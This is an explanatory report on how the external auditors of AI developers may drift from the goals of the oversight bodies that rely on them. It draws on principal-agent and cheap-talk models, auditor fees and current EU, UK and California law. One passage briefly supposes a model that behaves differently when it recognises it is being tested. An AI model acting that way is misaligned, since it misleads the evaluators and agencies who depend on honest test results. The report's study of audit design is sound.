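# Goal divergence between AI oversight bodies and the external auditors they rely on

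## Who inspects AI developers, and for whom

In AI auditing, an outside party examines an AI system or the company behind it. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds the system. An external auditor inspects it; people in the field call the auditor an evaluator if the work is mainly testing models. The oversight body, a public agency or another body acting for the public, wants the inspection and relies on the result.

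An oversight body usually turns to an auditor because it lacks the knowledge to do the inspection itself, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to tell whether the auditor did the job well. The auditor is an organisation with its own payroll, reputation and plans, so its goals in an inspection may differ from the oversight body's, and the difference can grow over the years.

### What passes between the three

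The oversight body gives the auditor a mandate, which consists of a question and a standard to answer it against. The oversight body, the developer, or a third party such as a charity pays the auditor. The developer provides access. The most limited form is an API, through which the auditor sends prompts to the model and reads its replies, as any customer could. Deeper access includes internal documents, staff interviews, and the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves).

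The oversight body that wanted an audit does not always receive the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors share their full reports with the developer's board and executives, and with regulators only "in some cases". Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The paper also surveys practice as of December 2025 and finds that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users.

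### Why oversight bodies delegate

An oversight body delegates when it relies on an auditor to inspect AI developers in its place, whether it appoints the auditor, licenses it, or merely recognises its work.

The usual case for delegating audits to private firms starts with staffing. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, to adjust when models and their risks change, and to match the pace of private companies. Much of the material is also confidential, often for good reason, so developers can't publish everything and let outsiders judge. Someone with expertise has to examine it in confidence, and keep doing so as the systems change. The paper also makes a political argument, that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Government would still have a large role, including setting minimum requirements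 for auditors and punishing negligent ones. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would get work under such a system, so their preference for private auditors should carry somewhat less weight.

The staffing argument is also weaker than it looks. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. They estimate that the whole field, including government institutes, has a few hundred full-time people. Expertise is scarce everywhere, but a government willing to pay can build a bigger team than the best-known private evaluators have. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources than the UK institute.

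Confidentiality can also be a reason for public bodies to do the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain and third parties could be harmed. In aviation, they take part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors.

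On that basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that examine the model's internals. This might require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US. Private firms would do much of the remaining work under public supervision. The study describes who conducts audits but doesn't measure whether the audits worked, so it is stronger evidence of which arrangements are common than of which are best.

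### Who appoints and who pays

A developer's influence over its auditor depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and who pays it. AI has at least a partial example of each main combination.

| Who appoints | Who pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Oversight body | EU AI Office contracts for risk modelling and model assessment |
| Oversight body | Developer | Ofcom's "skilled person" reports, for chatbots within the law's scope |
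| Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | California's independent verification organisations, once designated |
| Developer, freely | Developer or philanthropy | Current work by METR and Apollo Research |

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appoints and pays its outside evaluators. Its tender for outside technical help was worth €9.08 million, split into six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI (2026) announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The nonprofit and its partners will build risk models and assess frontier models for the Office over three years.

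For formal evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access as deep as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. The developer doesn't control who is appointed or what fee they receive. However, the pool of experts is small. One of FAR.AI's partners, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract from CAISI for similar work, so a gap in one organisation's biology tests could affect evaluations for two governments.

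Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the communications regulator Ofcom may appoint a "skilled person" to report to it on an online service. Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), requires the service's provider to pay that person directly and give all the assistance the person reasonably requires. When Ofcom makes the appointment, the provider can't reward a lenient report with another appointment. The Act also allows the provider to make the appointment, from people Ofcom has nominated or approved. This is a weak example for AI because Ofcom doesn't appear to have used the power on an AI service yet, and many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act unless they let users interact, search the internet or generate pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026).

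California is creating a list of licensed AI auditors. Its statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Developers may pay an IVO market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, whereas a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require every very large developer to do so, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Licensing can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer can still choose whichever qualified auditor seems easiest to please.

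For most outside evaluation of frontier models today, developers choose the evaluators themselves, not from an approved list, and negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The evaluators' funding comes from philanthropy and company payments. An oversight body may rely on the results even if it has no part in the contract. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors, and in return they are presumed to comply with the AI Act. This is delegation by recognition, in which the developer finds the auditor and the public authority gives weight to the result.

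### When the auditor is after something else

Goal divergence is a difference between what the oversight body wants from an inspection and what the auditor is pursuing. It can occur without the auditor being dishonest or even aware of it.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model is safe enough to release. It can't run the tests itself, so it relies on an evaluator with three weeks of access. Even "nobody can tell yet" would be a good answer for the agency. But an evaluator that depends on its research reputation might spend the three weeks on a novel experiment it can publish, and skip the dull repeat test that bears on the release. An evaluator hoping for a renewed contract might run the right tests, then soften the wording of a worrying result or leave the most awkward line of inquiry for next time. An overstretched evaluator that just wants to finish its checklist might run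 every test in the contract and stop there, even though the model has gained an ability that none of those tests measure. In each case, the agency gets a report that looks competent, and it can't easily tell that the report isn't the one it needed.

Some evidence suggests that these incentives are real. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators choose engagements partly for what they will learn, for instance whether they can pioneer a new type of access. Evaluators also depend on good relations with developers for future access, which the paper describes as an "implicit pressure" against findings that could endanger it. It also warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". These are insiders' accounts of incentives, not documented cases of an evaluator distorting a finding.

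Honest error and lack of access can also spoil an inspection, and to the agency both can look much like goal divergence. In honest error, the evaluator wants what the agency wants but gets it wrong, perhaps because the model's training data included the test questions and its scores therefore mean little. Access is limited because assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, and developers sometimes update the model during testing. Goal divergence is the difference that would remain between the evaluator's report and the one the agency needed if the evaluator had perfect skill and full access.

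That test is hard to apply because evaluations of AI models often miss failures, and a model may be capable of worse behaviour than any a tester finds. Honest mistakes therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator trying to please the developer would err in the same direction, so a run of mild reports proves little about anyone's motives. Lack of access can itself be a sign of divergent goals, since an evaluator that values its relationship with the developer may never ask to examine the model's internals.

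An auditor is independent when it has no tie to the developer that gives it a reason to change what it looks for or what it reports. Lawmakers test for this by listing ties. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, personnel or resources, contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission itself. The regulation does not say whether these appointments count for or against independence. One of California's criteria is that the auditor reaches its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses.

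Brundage and colleagues point out that even when payment that depends on the result is banned, an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. Other sectors treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. With so few frontier developers, an evaluator could find it hard to keep each client's share below either threshold.

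Independence would mostly help the agency against an evaluator that wants its contract renewed. An evaluator that wants a publication could have no tie to any developer and still leave the agency's question unanswered.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently, a government could treat outside evaluation as a private matter between developers and researchers. The EU regulation on appointing experts dates from July 2026, and California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from doing audits for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The headline overstates SB 813, which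 does not require any developer to undergo an audit. Developers also pledged during the year to admit outside evaluators, and incidents during model testing added to the pressure for outside evaluation. These developments give auditors' reports more weight, so the auditors' goals matter more.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Judging an auditor requires knowing the right answer without relying on that auditor. That answer can come from a second inspection of the same thing or from a fault that a researcher planted beforehand. Without either, a very large number of comparable inspections may show whether results shift when the auditor, the payer or the rules change.

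Most of the strongest evidence on how auditors' goals diverge from those of the oversight bodies that rely on them comes from outside AI. Older industries have long inspection records, official inquiries into failures, and experiments in which researchers changed how companies chose and paid their auditors. AI has little comparable evidence so far. Developers take part voluntarily, most assessments are one-off snapshots, and confidential contracts keep the details of particular audits out of public view. Formal models describe what auditors would do under assumed incentives, but they can't show how often real auditors do it. The published record of frontier evaluators and the texts of laws are useful evidence of what people have promised and disclosed, but they don't measure how auditors behave in practice.

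The AI field has good evidence of its own from tests with planted faults, in which researchers deliberately build a flaw into a model and count how often an auditor finds it. These tests measure auditors' skill but provide much less evidence about their motives.

Evidence from other industries applies only partly to AI. The wish for repeat business probably influences AI evaluators much as it does accountants. Pollution inspectors compare readings with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed threshold for a dangerous capability, and their criteria for a pass are often implicit. An AI evaluator whose aims differ from the agency's therefore has more room to act on them than a pollution inspector does, so findings from industries with firm limits may understate the problem in AI.

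## Models of how the two sides' goals come apart over time

Economists and political scientists usually analyse delegation with the principal-agent model. A principal hires an agent to do something, but the agent has its own aims and the principal can't easily see what it does. In AI auditing, the oversight body is the principal and the external auditor is the agent.

In the textbook principal-agent model, the principal can address diverging goals by monitoring the agent or by tying the agent's pay to results. Monitoring an AI auditor is hard because the oversight body lacks the technical knowledge to judge the work. Tying pay to results is also hard because the result that matters is whether the AI system does harm after release, and that harm may be rare, come late and have many causes besides a bad audit.

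The auditor's financial incentive to inspect carefully can be weak, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful inspection costs the auditor £100,000 more than a shallow one and reduces the chance that a missed fault comes to light before the auditor's contract ends from 5% to 2%. The careful inspection would save the auditor money only if an exposed fault cost it more than £3.3 million (£100,000 divided by 0.03). A nonprofit with twenty staff probably couldn't pay that much.

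The textbook model explains why an auditor might cut corners in a single inspection, but it doesn't explain drift, which is goal divergence that grows over time, because it assumes the two sides' goals conflict from the start.

### When conflict and knowledge can vary

The political scientists Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier relaxed that assumption in *Principal-Agent Models: An Expansion?* (1998). They let goal conflict, the principal's information and the agent's information each be either high or low, which gives eight combinations. The textbook case, in which the goals conflict and only the agent is well informed, is one of them.

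Applied to AI auditing, the eight combinations look roughly like this:

| Who understands the testing well | If the goals agree | If the goals conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Both hope the tests mean something | They quarrel without evidence that could settle it |
| Oversight body only | The auditor carries out instructions | The oversight body can spot bad work and replace the auditor |
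| Auditor only | The oversight body can safely leave the auditor alone | The auditor can pursue its own aims unseen |
| Both sides | They correct each other's mistakes | They argue over evidence that both can read |

When outside testing of frontier models began, governments and the people who founded the evaluators probably had mostly the same goals. Both wanted to know whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. Neither side knew much about how to test for this, though the evaluators knew more.

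After some years the evaluator has run many inspections, built its own tools and learned how each developer works. It also has a payroll to meet and a reputation to protect. If the oversight body hasn't kept up and the evaluator's aims have shifted even a little, the relationship has become a standard principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows more than the principal and has different goals. The oversight body may not notice, because its ignorance did little damage while the two sides' goals matched, and it had no reason to build the skills that would now reveal the change.

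The relationship can also change for the better. A government that hires its own specialists, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, could end up openly disagreeing with its auditors. This is less comfortable than trusting them, but officials can at least see what the disagreement is about.

Waterman and Meier's scheme classifies relationships but doesn't specify how quickly they change. It covers only two parties, so it leaves out the developer, who often has the strongest interest in what the auditor reports.

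### The developer's stake in silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole added a third party, a supervisor whom the principal hires to report on an agent. In AI auditing, the supervisor is the auditor and the agent is the developer being inspected. The agent has information the principal wants, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of it and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it, so it can always claim to have found nothing without being caught.

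When the supervisor finds proof, the agent's stake in concealment is what the agent would lose if the principal heard of the proof. The agent would give up at most that much to keep the supervisor quiet. The supervisor compares what it would get for silence with what the principal would give it for reporting.

Tirole's 1986 version lets favours pass from agent to supervisor at full value. In later work, from 1992, he assumed that some of the value gets lost on the way. That suits AI auditing, where a developer is more likely to offer an evaluator early access, a further contract or a job for one of its staff than an envelope of cash. Let *k* stand for what one unit of favour is worth to the supervisor. The supervisor stays honest if

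reward for reporting ≥ *k* × stake.

If the stake is 100 and *k* is 0.3, the largest favour the developer would offer is worth 30 to the auditor, so a reward of 30 keeps the auditor honest. If the stake rises to 1,000, the required reward rises to 300. If the reward stays at 30, the auditor gives up 270 by reporting.

An auditor can therefore become unreliable without anyone in it becoming less honest. The same people would have reported the proof when the stake was 100. This matters for AI because the commercial value of releasing a model on time can grow much faster than an evaluator's reasons for reporting bad news. Suppose those reasons, such as professional pride or the hope of more work from governments, add up to 60. With *k* at 0.3, they are enough while the stake is at most 200. If the stake starts at 100 and doubles every year, they are enough for one year. The developer doesn't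 have to offer anything, because an evaluator that has watched which competitors get invited back can work out how much business an awkward report would lose it.

The constant 0.3 is a simplification. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derived the loss in transit from the rest of the model and found that it depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. The sum above gives only the direction of the effect, so it is unsuitable for setting a fee.

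The oversight body could raise the reward. In Tirole's original model, this costs nothing extra if the supervisor doesn't mind risk. Suppose one inspection in ten turns up proof and the reward for reporting it is 300. The principal can cut the basic fee by 30 per inspection, and the supervisor's average pay stays the same. But a small evaluator has to pay salaries every month, even in years when it finds nothing, so it would want compensation for the uneven income. By the usual approximation in the economics of risk, that compensation grows with the square of the stake, so a tenfold rise in the stake makes it about a hundred times larger. Tirole found that supervision becomes useless to the principal if the supervisor can't bear any risk.

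Bonuses for bad news also work poorly when the auditor's findings are matters of judgement. A transcript in which a model carries out a forbidden task is hard evidence, since someone else can read it and perhaps run the test again. An evaluator's opinion that the model could probably do the task with better prompting is soft evidence, and a bonus for alarming opinions would encourage evaluators to give more of them. Soft reports can still be useful, however. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, showed that they have value whenever the supervisor and the supervised party collude while one of them still knows something the other doesn't. In AI auditing, that would be a reason to worry about an evaluator so close to a developer that neither knows anything the other doesn't.

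Another option is to make the stake smaller. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, found that when interest groups might sway a regulatory agency, organisations respond by reducing the groups' stake in its decisions. If a bad finding forces a developer to cancel a release, the developer's stake might be 1,000. If the finding means a month's delay while the developer adds safeguards, the stake might be 100, and a reward of 30 is enough again. However, a finding with mild consequences also does less to make developers careful, and for some dangers a month's delay would be far too little.

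Collusion may also occur before the inspection. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the agent can pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, so that there is never any proof to hide. The paper finds conditions under which the principal can ignore this kind of deal, which depend on how readily supervision produces information and how much it costs. This kind of collusion looks more worrying for AI, because an evaluator that suppresses a result leaves logs and colleagues who know about it, whereas one that never asked to see the model's internals leaves no such evidence.

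### The pull of future fees

In Tirole's model the favour is a side deal. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo pointed out in 1981 that ordinary fees can have a similar effect if the auditor expects them to continue.

Simunic and Stein (1986) set out this argument in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns about a client in the first year, so later audits of that client cost it less. Firms competing for a new client know this and bid below cost to win the work, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers its loss in later years, when its fees exceed its avoidable costs (the costs it would save by not doing the audit). The auditor loses that surplus if the client leaves early, so the client's freedom to leave can put pressure on the auditor.

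Suppose the surplus is 2 million a year, paid at the end of each of the next five years, and the auditor discounts future money at 10% a year. The surplus is worth

2/1.1 + 2/1.1² + 2/1.1³ + 2/1.1⁴ + 2/1.1⁵ ≈ 7.6 million

today. That is what the auditor puts at risk if it annoys the client. The 2 million has to be surplus and not simply revenue. An auditor that collects 2 million a year and spends 1.8 million of it on staff it could move to other work has only 0.2 million a year to lose, worth about 0.76 million over the five years. An evaluator with more requests than it can handle may be fairly independent even if one developer pays much of its budget.

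The amount at risk also depends on the length of the relationship. If the auditor has a non-renewable five-year term, the amount falls every year, to about 5 million with three years left and 1.8 million with one. If the client can keep renewing the term, the amount does not decline over time.

DeAngelo also saw an incentive for auditors to report faults. An auditor that hides a fault for one client may lose its other clients if they find out, so the surplus it earns from them acts as a bond for its good behaviour. If reporting a fault raises the chance of losing the 7.6 million client by 50 percentage points, reporting costs the auditor 3.8 million on average. If hiding the fault carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would drive away every other client, then with five other clients of the same size, hiding also costs 3.8 million on average. The auditor then has no financial reason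 to prefer either choice. With more than five other clients, it loses less on average by reporting. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

That is a problem for AI auditing, because there may not be six frontier developers who would each give the same evaluator a large contract. The bond could instead come from, for example, government contracts or donors who would leave after a scandal.

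Simunic and Stein questioned this argument, which depends on auditing having a significant learning curve. They noted that nobody had shown empirically that it does. A learning curve seems plausible for AI evaluators, since a second inspection should cost less once an evaluator has connected its tools to a developer's systems and cleared its staff for access, but this is also a guess.

The evidence from accounting is mixed. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were more cautious with large clients. Among companies that might be in financial distress, the larger ones were more likely to get a formal warning that they might not survive, which the study attributes to auditors protecting their reputations. *Contingent economic rents*, by contrast, reports an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the Big Five accounting firms, in which the researchers varied whether the auditor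 had low-balled and whether it earned other revenue from the client. The prospect of future surplus made partners keener to keep the client, and they began to interpret the information in the client's favour before they had reached a decision. If this incentive usually works that way, an auditor could favour a client and sincerely deny having done so.

An auditor's goals tend to shift towards those of whoever decides whether to renew its contract. If the oversight body decides, the auditor has a reason to please it, which is fine as long as the oversight body wants the truth.

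### Four routes of drift

Tirole and DeAngelo both describe an auditor whose goals shift towards those of the company it inspects. The goals of an oversight body and its auditor can also diverge in at least three other ways, each of which would look different to an outside observer.

**The auditor moves towards the developer.** A lasting shift of this kind is a form of capture, a term that also covers an oversight body that comes to serve the interests of the company it inspects. Possible signs are that the auditor writes milder reports for developers it has served for years than for new ones, plays down worrying findings between the draft the developer comments on and the final version, or stops asking for access that the developer once refused.

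None of this proves that an evaluator has drifted towards the developer's view, since a developer that has worked with an evaluator for years may have fixed its problems. The best way to check is to have a second auditor, with no history with the developer, inspect the same system. Drift can also improve an inspection, as when a developer shows that the test questions leaked into the model's training data and the evaluator drops the test. It is hard to think of other cases in which such drift serves the public.

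**The auditor moves towards its own aims.** An auditor's interest in research, publicity or growth may strengthen over the years. If it stops repeating old tests, nobody can compare this year's model with last year's. It might also announce striking results to the press before officials have read them, or lobby for rules that require more of the tests it sells.

Capture makes reports milder, but an evaluator seeking attention may make them more alarming. An oversight body that looks only for leniency would miss this second bias, and might take a series of alarming reports as a sign of the evaluator's independence.

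Divergence driven by evaluators' curiosity is the kind most likely to do some good. Suppose an agency pays for tests of biological knowledge, and the evaluator's researchers notice that the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. If they investigate, they neglect the work the agency ordered but find something it needed more. An oversight body that prevented every departure from its instructions would lose such discoveries. It would be more sensible to require the evaluator to finish the ordered tests and disclose any other work it did.

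In one model, the oversight body's goals change. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described this problem for legislation in 1992. Lawmakers who pass a statute worry about bureaucratic drift, in which the agency in charge of the statute strays from what they intended. They should also worry about what Shepsle named coalitional drift, in which an election gives control of the agency's budget and appointments to a different coalition that may want something else.

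It is hard to prevent both interference by later lawmakers and drift by the agency itself. Long fixed terms and secure funding protect an agency from later lawmakers, but they also make it harder to correct if it strays. An AI auditor with a ten-year mandate and guaranteed funding would survive a hostile government, but it would also stay in place if its own work got worse.

To outsiders, the oversight body's behaviour would appear to change while the auditor's methods and findings stayed much the same. Officials might stop publishing the reports, drop the questions about one kind of risk, or take no action on a finding that two years earlier would have delayed a release. A budget cut can cause these changes without any change of policy. *Formal and Real Authority*, an economic analysis of who actually makes decisions in organisations, describes an overloaded principal that loses effective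 control and approves proposals it hasn't had time to examine. An oversight body in that position would send fewer questions back to the auditor and accept reports sooner, leaving the auditor to make the decisions even if it didn't want to.

Whether the auditor should follow a change in the oversight body's aims depends on why the aims changed. If voters chose a government that openly promised lighter rules for AI, an auditor that keeps applying the old standard is overriding them. If officials want mild reports because a developer has won them over, the auditor serves the public by refusing. Zardkoohi et al., writing about company executives and shareholders, point out that a principal and an agent may agree while their actions affect third parties. If an oversight body and an auditor both want to avoid trouble, their goals don't diverge, but the people exposed to the AI system get a worse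 inspection than if the two had disagreed.

Laffont and Tirole give a reason to expect that developers will win officials over more easily as the expertise gap widens. In their model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much less the political side knows than the regulated industry.

**The technology outgrows the mandate.** Here neither the auditor's goals nor the oversight body's change, but the contract's list of tests goes out of date. A mandate from the chatbot era might require auditors to test whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, but not to test what the model does when it can run code and use other software for hours without supervision.

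According to Simunic and Stein, a second 1981 paper by DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor that discovers 80% of serious faults and reports 90% of those it discovers would report 72% of all serious faults to the oversight body. If the technology then changed so that half of all serious faults fell outside the listed tests, the auditor would discover 40% and report 36%, even though its honesty and its skill at the tests it runs hadn't changed. Rules about fees and conflicts of interest would not help it find the faults outside those tests.

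Compliance looks excellent because the auditor completes every test on time. But scores on the old tests bunch near the top or bottom and no longer distinguish one model from another, while incidents and outside research reveal problems that no report mentioned. An auditor that goes beyond its mandate in this situation probably serves the public, although the developer may fairly object to an open-ended search that it never agreed to. An oversight body can reduce the conflict by specifying a question, such as whether the system could help an amateur make a pathogen, and letting the auditor change the tests used to answer it. That discretion also gives the auditor more room to pursue its own aims.

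One route can also lead to another. Suppose an oversight body loses its technical staff to a budget cut. It can no longer run a competition to appoint an auditor, so it lets each developer pick one from an approved list. The auditor and its fees stay the same, but the 7.6 million of future surplus now depends on the developer's goodwill.

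## What theory says the auditor's expertise changes

An oversight body hires an auditor for knowledge it doesn't have, so if it chose a less knowledgeable auditor that was easier to control, it would lose some of the expertise it is paying for. In 2020 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl called this the governor's dilemma, where a governor is anyone who governs through an intermediary. A capable intermediary is hard to control because the governor needs what it provides, and tight control can weaken the abilities for which the governor chose it.

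### Competence against control

An agency could control an AI evaluator by approving every test in advance, forbidding it to publish without permission and barring it from commercial work with developers. These rules would make it harder for the evaluator to pursue its own aims. But testers who notice odd behaviour may need to follow it up the same day, before the developer updates the model. Good researchers may leave if they can't publish. And an evaluator that sees models only when the agency sends them will probably learn less than a rival that works with developers all year.

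Abbott and his colleagues see the dilemma as a problem of power as well as information. An agency that knows exactly what its evaluator is doing, and dislikes it, may still have to put up with it if the only other evaluator able to do the work has no free staff. The agency's power also depends on where the evaluator's authority comes from. An agency can revoke a licence it granted, but METR and Apollo Research built their reputations without one.

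Power shifts further towards the evaluator as it gains experience and the agency loses specialists, because the evaluator becomes harder to replace. The agency can still enforce deadlines, report formats and lists of required tests, since this takes little technical knowledge. These requirements take up the evaluator's time, but the agency learns little from them about whether the evaluator's aims have changed.

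Governments can regain some control. According to *Balancing Competence and Control*, a chapter on European regulation, the EU and its member states created the European Aviation Safety Agency because they could not rein in the existing networks of aviation safety regulators. They then had another specialised body to control.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that a principal facing an agent with an intermediate bias prefers an amateur to a more capable agent. An amateur AI auditor might run a published list of tests and report the scores. It would miss a lot but have little room to steer the result.

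### What a biased expert can credibly say

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert advising a decision-maker who can't check what the expert says. How much the expert can usefully communicate depends on how far apart their goals are. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the simplest version of this model, which fits AI auditing.

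An agency must decide how freely a developer may release a model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without conditions). The right answer, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the auditor learns its exact value. The agency wants its decision to equal θ, but the auditor favours the developer and wants the decision to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is the auditor's bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one it wanted.

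If the agency took reports at face value, an auditor with a bias of 0.05 that found 0.50 would report 0.55. An agency that knew this would subtract 0.05, so the auditor would report 0.60, and exact numbers would soon carry no information. Broad categories work better because the auditor can exaggerate only by reporting the next category, which may move the agency's decision further than the auditor wants.

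In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the auditor therefore reveals only which of *N* intervals contains θ. At each boundary it must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, and this makes each interval 4*b* wider than the one below it. Even if the lowest interval has almost no width, the others need 4*b*, 8*b* and so on. These widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1. The largest possible number of distinct messages is therefore the largest *N* for which

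2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, three messages need 0.6 of the scale and four would need 1.2, so the auditor can send only three. The boundaries between them fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The agency responds with the midpoint of the interval the auditor reports, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An auditor that finds 0.10 would like a decision of 0.15. It reports the lowest category honestly, because 0.07 is closer to 0.15 than 0.30 is.

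With *b* = 0.2, only two messages are possible, and the boundary between them is at 0.10, so the auditor can say only whether a model is among the most dangerous tenth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, and the agency learns nothing from it.

If an auditor leans towards developers, the intervals are narrow at the dangerous end and wide at the safe end, so the agency can believe quite detailed bad news from it but learns much less from its good news. The pattern reverses for an auditor that leans towards alarm.

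When *b* is 0.05, an equilibrium can have at most three distinct messages. There is always another equilibrium in which the auditor's reports carry no information and the agency ignores them.

The result also depends on the expert's information lying on a single scale. Wolitzky describes work on experts who know about several things at once, which finds that even a seller who cares only about making a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better. By analogy, an evaluator that always wants a release to go ahead might still say honestly whether the model's cyber risk or its biological risk is greater. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, because it relies on the expert not caring which answer it gives. An evaluator that sells biology tests would have a reason to say that the biological risk is greater.

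### When the auditor's finding should bind

An agency could instead commit in advance to accepting whatever the auditor decides. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal does better by handing the decision to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as their goals don't differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty.

On the scale from 0 to 1, an auditor whose finding binds chooses θ + *b* every time, so the agency's loss is *b*². With no advice at all, the agency's best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12. If the agency decides after hearing the most informative advice available, its expected loss is

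1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the cost of having only *N* categories, and the second is the extra cost of their unequal widths.

| Auditor's bias | Messages | Loss if the agency decides on advice | Loss if the finding binds | Loss with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
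| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

The square roots of these losses give the typical size of the error. With a bias of 0.05, a binding finding misses the right answer by 0.05, while a decision based on advice typically misses by about 0.13. The agency loses more from the vagueness of honest advice than it would from the bias itself.

Delegation stops benefiting the agency when *b*² exceeds 1/12, that is, when the bias exceeds about 0.29. If the agency could tell by itself that θ lay in the upper half of the scale, its loss without advice would fall to about 0.021, and delegation would stop helping at a bias of about 0.14. So the less an agency knows, the more bias it should tolerate in an auditor whose findings are binding. But an agency that knows little is also badly placed to notice the bias growing.

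Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an auditor that expects the agency to overrule some findings will slant its proposals. Legislators might find this hard to accept, since a veto looks like a harmless precaution.

Later work limits the case for delegation in several ways that matter for AI. Many release decisions are closer to a yes-or-no choice than to choosing a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for yes-or-no decisions, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome if the principal has no information of its own. Either way, a more biased agent gets more bad projects accepted.

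An evaluator also chooses what to find out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), the expert decides how much to learn about its own interests and about the decision-maker's. It learns only what serves itself if it has the power to decide, but also learns what matters to the decision-maker if it has to persuade them. In this model, the decision-maker therefore does better by keeping the decision. An evaluator that would rather run a publishable experiment than the agency's dull repeat test resembles this expert more than Dessein's, who already knows the answer.

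A go-between can also make advice more useful. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who receives a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, the senior official's filtering can make taking advice better than delegating the decision. An agency with a cautious specialist on staff might get a similar benefit by having that person read the evaluator's reports first.

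### When the agency doesn't know the bias or the skill

These calculations all assume that the agency knows the auditor's bias. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.05 when it has grown to 0.3. The agency still expects reports in three categories and responds with decisions of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The auditor now never reports the most dangerous category, because even for a model at 0 it wants a decision of 0.30. It reports the middle category for models below about 0.22 and the safest category for the rest. The agency's expected loss is then 0.061, nearly four times the 0.016 it calculates. If the agency had made the auditor's finding binding, the loss would have been 0.09, which is worse than having no auditor.

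The agency might notice that the auditor never uses the worst category, which should come up in about 13% of inspections. But frontier developers don't release many models, and over ten inspections, an auditor whose bias really was 0.05 would still have about a 24% chance of never using it.

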